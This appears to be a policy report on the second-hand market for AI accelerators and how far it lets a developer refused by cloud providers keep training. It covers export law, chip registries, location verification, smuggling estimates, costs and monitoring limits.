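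The developer still needs some chips with fast links to update the model, and has to send the new version to every server from time to time. A 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB, which takes about six seconds to send over a 25 GB-per-second network card but 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. If the servers' copies fall too far behind, their answers become less useful for training the new version. A sensible arrangement would be to use a few newer servers to update the model and many older ones to generate answers.

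Cheap 16 GB V100s gain much less from any of this. Running the 8-billion-parameter model, all 128 together generated long answers more slowly than a single H100. A100s, preferably with 80 GB, are a better choice for a buyer who wants old chips for reinforcement learning.

### Training over several sites

An owner who can't find enough power in one building could split the chips among several. Exchanging gradients over the internet after every step would be very slow, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of what changed. Each site has to hold the whole model, which for 70 billion parameters takes at least two servers of 80 GB A100s or four servers of the 40 GB version in the eBay cluster.

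Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was the largest public pretraining run of this kind at the time, according to its developers. Participants connected over the internet trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and they could join or leave during the run. Training used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one and a half times as much as GPT-3 but about a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between groups of chips. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, Prime Intellect used volunteers' GPUs in many locations to generate answers and a central group of chips to update the model. INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the open-weight model it started from, so the project is stronger evidence that this arrangement works than that it adds much capability.

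## Which controls follow a resold chip, and what China's experience shows

US export law treats a used accelerator the same as a new one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the law, which applies to a chip wherever it is and however many owners it has had. The law covers Nvidia's chips even though they are made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. A German company therefore needs a US license to sell its old A100s to a buyer in China, just as Nvidia would. Hardly any of this law applies when one American firm sells servers to another.

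### Export and re-export law

Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on its speed, which BIS turns into a score:

score = peak dense speed in teraFLOP/s × bits per number

Since October 2023 the main limit has been 4,800 points. The A100 is just above it, with 4,992 (312 × 16), and the H100 scores about 15,800. The V100 scores only 2,000 and is also below the lower limits for chips that are fast for their size, so an exporter can usually send V100s to China without a license. Separate rules on military users and sanctioned countries still apply.

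For chips above the limit, BIS requires a license for exports to China and dozens of other countries, and for sales anywhere to companies headquartered in China. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that in November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

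The November rules also cover renting. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that a data center outside the United States now needs a license to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centers already over that limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. If BIS counts these points as it does for single chips, 12 million equals about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. By that count, a foreign company that lawfully acquired Core 4's 9,600 A100s could rent only a quarter of them to companies based in China without a license.

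### Sales inside the United States

A reseller in Minnesota needs no license to sell A100s to a customer in Texas. It breaks export law if it sells them knowing that the customer will ship them abroad illegally, so a careful seller looks into suspicious orders. But the law does not require sellers to find out what an American buyer will use the chips to compute.

Sanctions do apply to domestic sales. The Treasury Department keeps a list of people and organizations that Americans may not do business with, and a seller can be liable even if it did not know its customer was on the list. Many firms therefore check names before they ship. These checks stop only buyers that the government has already sanctioned. A cloud company can refuse a customer for reasons that would never put the customer on a sanctions list, and no rule requires it to warn hardware sellers.

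Some general business rules create records. For example, a company that receives more than $10,000 in cash has to report the payer to the government. Bank transfers also create records, but nobody examines them for GPU purchases.

No federal rule requires an American reseller to record who owns each chip after a domestic sale, tell Nvidia or the government about the sale, or ask about the buyer's plans. The owner doesn't have to report the cluster either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required owners of very large clusters to report them, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order initially set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second in one data center. Core 4's eBay cluster has a peak 16-bit speed of 3 × 10^18 operations per second, or 3% of that threshold, so its buyer would not have had to report it under that order.

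Nvidia is stricter with its own customers. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that it now requires neoclouds to hand over their client lists before it allocates new chips, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. But Nvidia normally has no contract with someone who buys from a reseller.

### An ownership registry

A registry would record each chip's owner, much as governments record the owners of cars. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version as part of a plan for governments to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, and developers would keep a record of how they trained it. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips against those records. Because inspectors could not sample chips they did not know about, the plan included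 a directory of who owns each advanced chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described an international registry to which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

The best argument for a registry is that it can include chips already sold. It requires only serial numbers and a legal duty for owners to report, whereas Shavit's snapshots require support from the chip. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so their filings alone would cover most of it. Resellers that offer warranties presumably keep serial numbers already.

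The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how useful such records can be. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Comparing the two numbers revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where they were or whether anyone had broken the law.

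A registry's main weakness is that it relies on owners to report truthfully. Universities and small firms would fill in the forms, but a group with something to hide would have a reason not to. Inspectors would also need proof of disposal for broken chips, because otherwise they couldn't tell a scrapped chip from a missing one. If Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers fail at the 0.8% annual rate seen in the Delta supercomputer's H100s, owners will discard about 32,000 of them a year.

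A law could give existing owners, say, a year to register their chips. The unregistered stock might then shrink quickly to chips whose owners ignore the law. A100s would be the hardest to trace because many have already left their first owners or soon will. A registry that began in 2027 would track Hoppers much better, since most have not yet reached the used market.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

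Location checks are much closer to becoming law than a registry. In the most discussed method, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that responds to a server within 2 milliseconds is at most about 200 km away from it. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

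The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the method can't distinguish between two nearby data centers or show who is using a chip.

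Location verification looks cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The institute's researchers thought the necessary update to the chips' firmware, their built-in software, might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, also expects little work for Nvidia in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

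Industry groups dispute this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

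Security is a more serious objection than cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Foreign customers may also distrust hardware that reports to the American government and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. CAIS Action Fund answers that the software would be open to inspection and controlled by the chip's owner, and that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. This is a good answer for a cloud company worried about sabotage, but it also means that the checks work best when the owner cooperates. A firm that hopes to buy more chips from Nvidia has much more reason to install the software than someone who buys only second-hand.

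The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law on 5 December 2026, but it was not law yet. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. By July, Senate leaders planned to include it in the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Megaspeed investigation drew wider attention to the issue in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this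 one.

The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", compared with 180 days in the original bill. Commerce could choose location signals, company statements or inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, and argues that only random or short-notice visits would be reliable. She says she has no legal training, but her point is familiar from nuclear inspections. Commerce could act on it without a change to the bill.

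The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. If the final law keeps that wording and covers the A100, it would apply to a sale of used A100s between two companies in Malaysia but not to the same sale between two companies in Ohio. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the bill, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", fits this reading. A chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner might not need a mechanism either.

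Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could serve this purpose. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date and did not list the chips involved. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Nvidia lists support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the A100 or V100. Attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and configuration, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

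This gap may narrow. Researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, and *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that Nvidia was looking at options for both Hopper and Ampere, the A100's generation. Commerce could still inspect chips that lack the necessary features, whatever their age, but inspections need staff, and BIS has had few people to spare. Tips can expose illegal exports of old chips as easily as new ones, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

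### Controls built into new chips

Other proposals would build the control into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes chips that need a periodically renewed license to keep working at full capacity. A regulator or manufacturer could decline to renew the license of a chip that had gone missing. Shavit's snapshots, also built into the chip, would give inspectors evidence of what it had trained.

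Such features could keep working after a domestic resale, even an unrecorded one. A second owner would have to identify itself to renew the license, so American companies could no longer resell chips to each other unnoticed.

The objection is that whoever controls the licenses can switch off other people's computers. Someone who stole the signing keys, or a government in a trade dispute, could shut down hospitals and businesses along with the intended target. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches and should not have them. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, so Congress would need to pass a different law to impose licensing.

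These features would also be missing from every chip sold before they were introduced. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, so even if Congress acted in 2027, the first chips with new hardware controls might not appear until 2029 or 2030.

Old chips will outlast that delay. If 0.8% of the 4 million Hoppers fail each year, about 3.8 million will still work after six years. At McNulty's much higher estimate of 9% a year, 2.3 million will. Reaching the European Union's threshold in 90 days would take roughly 3,250 H100s, less than 0.15% of even the lower number. The uncovered chips will soon be too slow to compete at the frontier, but they will probably remain useful well into the 2030s for training a model of a given ability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute required.

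### How many chips reached China illegally

China is the largest market where buyers can't freely get the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

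Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling. The first began with 12 cases from indictments and news reports, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that the known cases make up about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

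The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and individual sellers described volumes ranging from dozens of chips a month to a single order of 2,000.

The two results are close, but both ranges are very wide, and the first depends on two cases for almost 90% of its alleged total. About 141,000 of the H100-equivalents come from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and 111,000 from the chips that Megaspeed could not account for. No court has ruled on either case. The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went there. Its range for Megaspeed, where the evidence comes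 from news reports instead of an indictment, starts at zero.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a similar total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. His work and Epoch AI's both build on an earlier study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The totals are less certain than the existence of large-scale smuggling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

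### Chinese demand for older chips

Most of the smuggled computing power came from recent chips. Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and that about 83% were Hoppers. If the rest were A100s, those roughly 29,000 chips supplied only 6% of that year's smuggled compute. CNAS estimated that A100s made up a larger share of the chips, about a third of 136,000. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 trade was split about evenly between Hoppers and Blackwells. Chinese buyers with enough money evidently preferred new chips, even at a higher price.

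Even so, older chips still have a market in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen specialized in repairing Nvidia's A100s and H100s, and that one of them fixed up to 500 AI chips a month. Owners who can't easily replace a chip have more reason to repair it.

Demand for the A100 in China rose sharply when supply tightened in 2026. James reported that the price of A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 in June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Some buyers adapted gaming GPUs instead. If each server held eight GPUs, the price per GPU rose from roughly $3,400 to about $10,250. That was high for a chip from 2020, but not far above what a lawful buyer elsewhere might have paid for a good one. Compute Exchange's third-quarter range for an 80 GB A100 was $7,000 to $9,500 without a server. The comparison is rough because the Chinese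 servers may have held the 40 GB version.

The price may stay high. The defense bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licenses to sell there. Chinese companies that lose access to both will have to rely more on domestic chips and on the older Nvidia hardware already in the country.

### Applying the Chinese evidence to a small group

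Export controls made chips more expensive in China without ending the supply. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although in one case the markup was under 30% ($230 million for chips that cost $180 million). The June price rise is better evidence that enforcement works, because it followed a specific crackdown and affected even old servers. But growing demand could also have caused that rise, and nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer chips entered China in 2026.

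China's experience is weak evidence about how easily a small group that cloud companies have refused could get chips. China's market has many wealthy customers, and selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so brokers can advertise, specialize and repair what they sell. If one broker is caught, other sellers can replace them. A small group that needed smuggled chips elsewhere would have to find a supplier without such a market, and one arrest could end its project.

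A small developer, however, needs far fewer chips. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. That would be a large cluster for a small developer but less than 0.05% of Epoch AI's total. Controls that noticeably reduce a country's supply could still leave enough chips for an order of that size.

A group inside the United States can buy A100s from an American reseller without a license if it is not under sanctions and does not plan to export them. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25% does not apply to such a purchase, because there is no illegal export to detect.

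## Judging how far used hardware weakens a cloud cutoff

A cloud company or government that cuts off a developer may want to stop a training run immediately, delay the project, make it more expensive, limit its size, or keep monitoring the developer's work. Used hardware does little to help a developer whose run has just stopped, but a developer who can wait to acquire it can start again where the cloud provider can't monitor the work. The scale of the new run depends on how many chips and how much power the developer can find.

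### Stopping a run at once

A cloud company can stop a training run quickly because it controls the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) rate closing a customer's account as "highly feasible" and note that providers already do it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer has to possess chips or rent them, and that whoever possesses a chip can keep everyone else from using it.

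If a developer buys used chips after a cutoff, its training run stays stopped until the new machines work. Only a developer that already owns chips can keep training, usually more slowly. For example, if a run on 512 rented H100s has 30 days left when the provider closes the account, the developer would need 240 days to finish it on 64 H100s of its own.

The developer also needs a saved copy of the half-trained model. A full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 980 GB (14 bytes per parameter) and takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A developer that downloads a copy every night loses at most a day's work. One that keeps every copy with the provider loses the whole run if the provider also blocks access to stored files. A cutoff without notice is therefore the most effective kind, but it also does the most damage to a customer that the provider suspends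 by mistake.

### Delay and cost

After the run stops, the delay depends on how soon the developer can get chips working and how fast they are:

delay = time to buy and install chips + remaining training time on them − remaining training time in the cloud

The first term is the least certain. Compute Exchange's Carmen Li told SiliconANGLE that used hardware is the fastest and cheapest way for many organizations to expand, but she gave no delivery times. The estimates below assume two to four months for a few servers and six to 12 months for thousands of chips. The larger order takes longer mainly because the buyer has to find enough power. A group that expects a refusal can avoid this wait by buying its chips beforehand.

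Sastry and colleagues suggest that limits on compute may delay a capability but not prevent it. Governments could use the extra time to prepare defenses. But the delay shrinks somewhat because training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, a group that starts six months late needs 58% as much compute for the same result. A 90-day run then takes 52 days, and the group finishes a little under five months late.

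The added cost depends on how long the group wants the chips. Renting 64 H100s for 90 days costs about $360,000 at Valdi's one-year rate of $2.60 per GPU-hour, though a short contract would probably cost more. Buying them costs about $2 million, plus $80,000 to house and power them for the 90 days. If the group can then sell them for 70% of the purchase price, its net cost is $680,000, or nearly twice the rent. If it can't sell them, its cost is almost six times the rent. Over two years or more of use, owning costs about the same as renting, so a cutoff adds little cost, though the group needs the cash up front.

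### The limit on scale

Used hardware weakens this effect of a cutoff the least. Sastry and colleagues expected that groups without access to the best chips would use larger numbers of weaker ones, and this substitution works up to a point. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days, and the yearly supply of used Hopper chips is, by a rough estimate, 8,000 to 285,000. A patient buyer with enough money could probably find enough chips to reach the threshold.

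Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,500 H100s or 103,000 A100s. That is four times the low estimate of a year's supply of H100s, or about half the high estimate for A100s. The H100 servers alone would need up to 41 MW, nearly four times what was available in Northern Virginia in 2026. A group that no cloud will serve is therefore likely to hit a limit somewhere between the two thresholds. But it may never need that much compute if it starts from an open-weight model.

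### Keeping a project in view

Cloud providers record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the machines are connected. Heim and colleagues think this information is enough to recognize a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites tests in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but notes that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

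The provider's records stop when the customer leaves, and Ansari points out that they never covered machines on the customer's own premises. A cutoff can therefore make a suspicious project harder to follow. A provider that suspects a customer but has no proof might do more good by reporting the customer and letting the work continue for a while. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let US providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

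*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains why an owner is harder to monitor than a tenant. A tenant controls only its own programs, while an owner also controls the operating system and hardware, so it could switch off the monitoring or send false readings. Preventing this would take tamper-resistant features in the chip, which the A100s and H100s now in use don't have.

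Electricity use gives some information about a large cluster but little about a small one. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari. Core 4's eBay cluster of 9,600 A100s would use up to 190,000 kWh a day, which its landlord and electricity supplier would notice. Eight H100 servers would use about 2,000 kWh a day, less than a typical supermarket. Even a high reading does not show what the machines are doing, and Ansari found no study of how often people monitoring power use would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

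Landlords are a better source of information, though a group with its own building has no landlord to ask. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) advises data center operators to know which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. The advice is about avoiding liability under export law, so a landlord could follow it without asking whether a project is safe.

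### The case for clouds as a point of control

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with banks, which check customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments on behalf of regulators. They want providers to do the same for AI, and also to protect models from theft. Each provider serves many developers, so a government can oversee a whole industry through a few companies. Only some providers can host a frontier training run. If a threshold is just above the compute of current models, a developer training the next generation would have to split the run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each.

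Heim and colleagues also consider developers that own their chips, and argue that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. But when the developer and the provider are the same company, no independent party checks the work or can cut it off. They suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections, among other measures.

These remedies work better for companies such as Google and Meta, whose data centers are well known, than for a used cluster that no regulator has heard of. Some later proposals therefore combine cloud checks with controls on the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats customer checks as a complement to tracing hardware, and *The Closing Window* assumes that governments will first gather AI chips into data centers they can monitor. Thousands of chips in private hands would make that first step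 much harder.

The 2024 proposals were about frontier models, so a small used cluster would not make them a failure. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, and cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Critics doubt that the approach works for domestic oversight at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers, and that on-chip monitoring would be a government-mandated security hole. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports objections that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. It also doubts that providers could legally and profitably monitor what people compute on rented hardware at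 the necessary scale. These are good arguments against monitoring everyone's work, but they matter less for cutoffs. For example, Microsoft disabled services for the Israeli defense unit without opening its files.

American rules on customer checks have mostly concerned foreigners. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed making US cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but the rule was still not in force in March 2025 (AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). A January 2026 rule makes strict screening of remote users a condition of some licenses to export chips to China (Federal Register, 2026).

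On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for the government to require US clouds to screen customers that develop AI and to report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. If every US cloud had to screen its customers, a group refused by one would have a harder time finding another and would have more reason to own chips.

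A different kind of law could affect owned chips directly. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Such an order could apply even if the developer did not use a cloud provider, but the department would first have to know that the system existed.

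### Comparing used chips with a refused buyer's other options

Used chips weaken a cutoff only if they let a group do something it could not do as easily another way. The table compares four options. The first three provide about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount that 64 H100s supply in 90 days. Waiting times are assumptions.

| Option | Wait before training starts | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
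| Another cloud | Days to weeks | About $360,000 | The next provider may also refuse, or have no chips free |
| Used H100 servers | 2–4 months | $1.2–2.0 million, plus running costs | Power, repairs and staff |
| New B200 servers | 2–4 months, longer in a shortage | $2.0–2.4 million, plus running costs | Supply and up-front cost |
| Further training of an open-weight model on one used H100 server | Weeks | $150,000–180,000, plus running costs | The downloaded model has to be nearly good enough already |

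For a small project, another cloud is the easiest option by far. Friedman's blog post *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* puts the number of companies renting out GPUs at more than 300, though it is a weak source for the exact count. Suppose 300 providers decide independently, and each has a 99% chance of refusing a particular customer. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only ten providers have enough chips for the project, the chance falls to about 10%. Cutoffs should therefore work much better against large projects than small ones.

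Real providers do not decide independently, since a public scandal or a shared warning can make many refuse at the same time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year. It says providers would probably also need a way to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. Twice-yearly reports would help investigators afterward, but a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports.

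New hardware is often a better choice than used hardware for a group that can afford it. American sellers of new or used chips do not have to ask domestic buyers what they plan to train. At the scale of the eBay cluster, new B200s would do the same language-model training for about the same purchase price and use less than a fifth of the power. Used chips are better when new ones are sold out, when the buyer has little cash but cheap electricity, or when the buyer wants to avoid dealing with Nvidia and its main distributors.

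If a group can get what it wants by training an open-weight model a little further, neither the cutoff nor the used market matters much. That takes one server for a few days, which is easy to rent or buy. Smith presents customer screening as an added safeguard for open-weight models, according to The News International. Screening could catch a customer that adapts such a model on a large rented cluster, but it would miss a group that uses its own machine.

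Used chips weaken a cloud cutoff most when a project needs more than a few servers, every suitable cloud provider refuses it, and new hardware is unavailable or too expensive. Few small developers are likely to be in that position.

### Three hypothetical cases

The estimates below apply this comparison to three hypothetical buyers. The costs are based on prices quoted in 2026, and the delays are based on the assumed waiting times.

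| Buyer | Used hardware | Delay | Cost | Attainable training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab priced out of renting | 8 A100s | 2–4 months | About $100,000 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year |
| Start-up dropped by its provider in mid-project | 64 H100s | 2–4 months | $1.2–2.0 million | 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days |
| Well-funded group refused on safety grounds | 9,600 A100s | 7–13 months | About $70 million | 10^25 FLOP in about 130 days |

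A university lab with a $100,000 grant could have bought five A100s in September 2024, at the $19,000 each quoted in *$100K or 100 Days*, a study of training models on academic budgets. At Compute Exchange's 2026 price range for used 80 GB A100s, eight cost $56,000 to $76,000, which leaves at least $24,000 of the grant for the rest of the server. That eight-GPU server could repeat the training run of Puro-2B in a little over six months.

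How soon the server pays for itself depends most on how many hours the lab uses it. Renting eight A100s all year would cost about $90,000 at Philpot's lowest rate of $1.29 per GPU-hour. If the university provides the space and the lab pays 12 cents per kWh, the purchase pays for itself in 14 months at full use, 29 months at half use and nearly five years at quarter use. A lab that trains models only before conference deadlines should rent if it can get the funding.

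Suppose the start-up's cloud provider closes its account 45 days into a 90-day run on 64 H100s. Finishing the run at another cloud would cost about $180,000 and might delay it by only a few weeks. Used servers would cost roughly 7 to 11 times as much, and the start-up would also have to pay its employees while it waited two to four months.

The outcome depends mostly on whether another provider has room and will accept the customer. In a shortage like that of early 2026, even a start-up that had done nothing wrong could have trouble finding one. If it had not saved a copy of its model outside the first cloud, it would also have to repeat 45 days of training. Used servers are a reasonable choice if the start-up expects to need them for another two years, but a poor one if it only wants to finish this run.

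**The well-funded group** could rent 3,250 H100s in the cloud and reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days for about $18 million. Without cloud access, it might buy a cluster like the one on eBay for $59.7 million. Finding 8 MW of power and getting 1,200 servers to work might take six to 12 months, and the training would take about 130 days, allowing for breakdowns. Rent and electricity during training would add about $8 million, and spare chips another $2 million. The cutoff would therefore delay the group by seven to 13 months and nearly quadruple its costs.

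New B200s would serve this group better, so removing every used A100 from the market would hardly slow it.

The crucial assumption for this group is that it needs 10^25 FLOP. The cutoff gives governments most of a year to respond if the dangerous capability takes a large training run, but it delays the group by a few weeks at most if the group can get that capability by adapting an open-weight model on one server.

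### Who would bear the burden of resale controls

A government could try to close the gap by making used accelerators harder to buy, for example by requiring sellers to check each buyer's identity and plans. If the check took a month, it would lengthen the delay for the university and the start-up by a quarter to a half, but the well-funded group's delay by only 8% to 14%. The group could also hire lawyers to handle the paperwork, while the university lab might give up on the purchase.

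Heim and colleagues warn that regulating cloud providers and their customers can keep smaller companies out of the market and concentrate power among the largest providers. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, similarly thinks Microsoft's proposals look like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. Limits on chip resale would add to the problem by making small developers more dependent on the cloud companies that can cut them off.

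Exempting small purchases would spare most lawful buyers from checks. If checks applied only to orders above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the lab and the start-up would be exempt, but a sale of the whole eBay cluster would not. However, a buyer could assemble the same cluster from 40 separate lots of 240 A100s, each equal to only about 76 H100s. Detecting this would require a record of purchases across sellers, such as an ownership registry. New chips would need the same checks, or the well-funded group would buy B200s instead.
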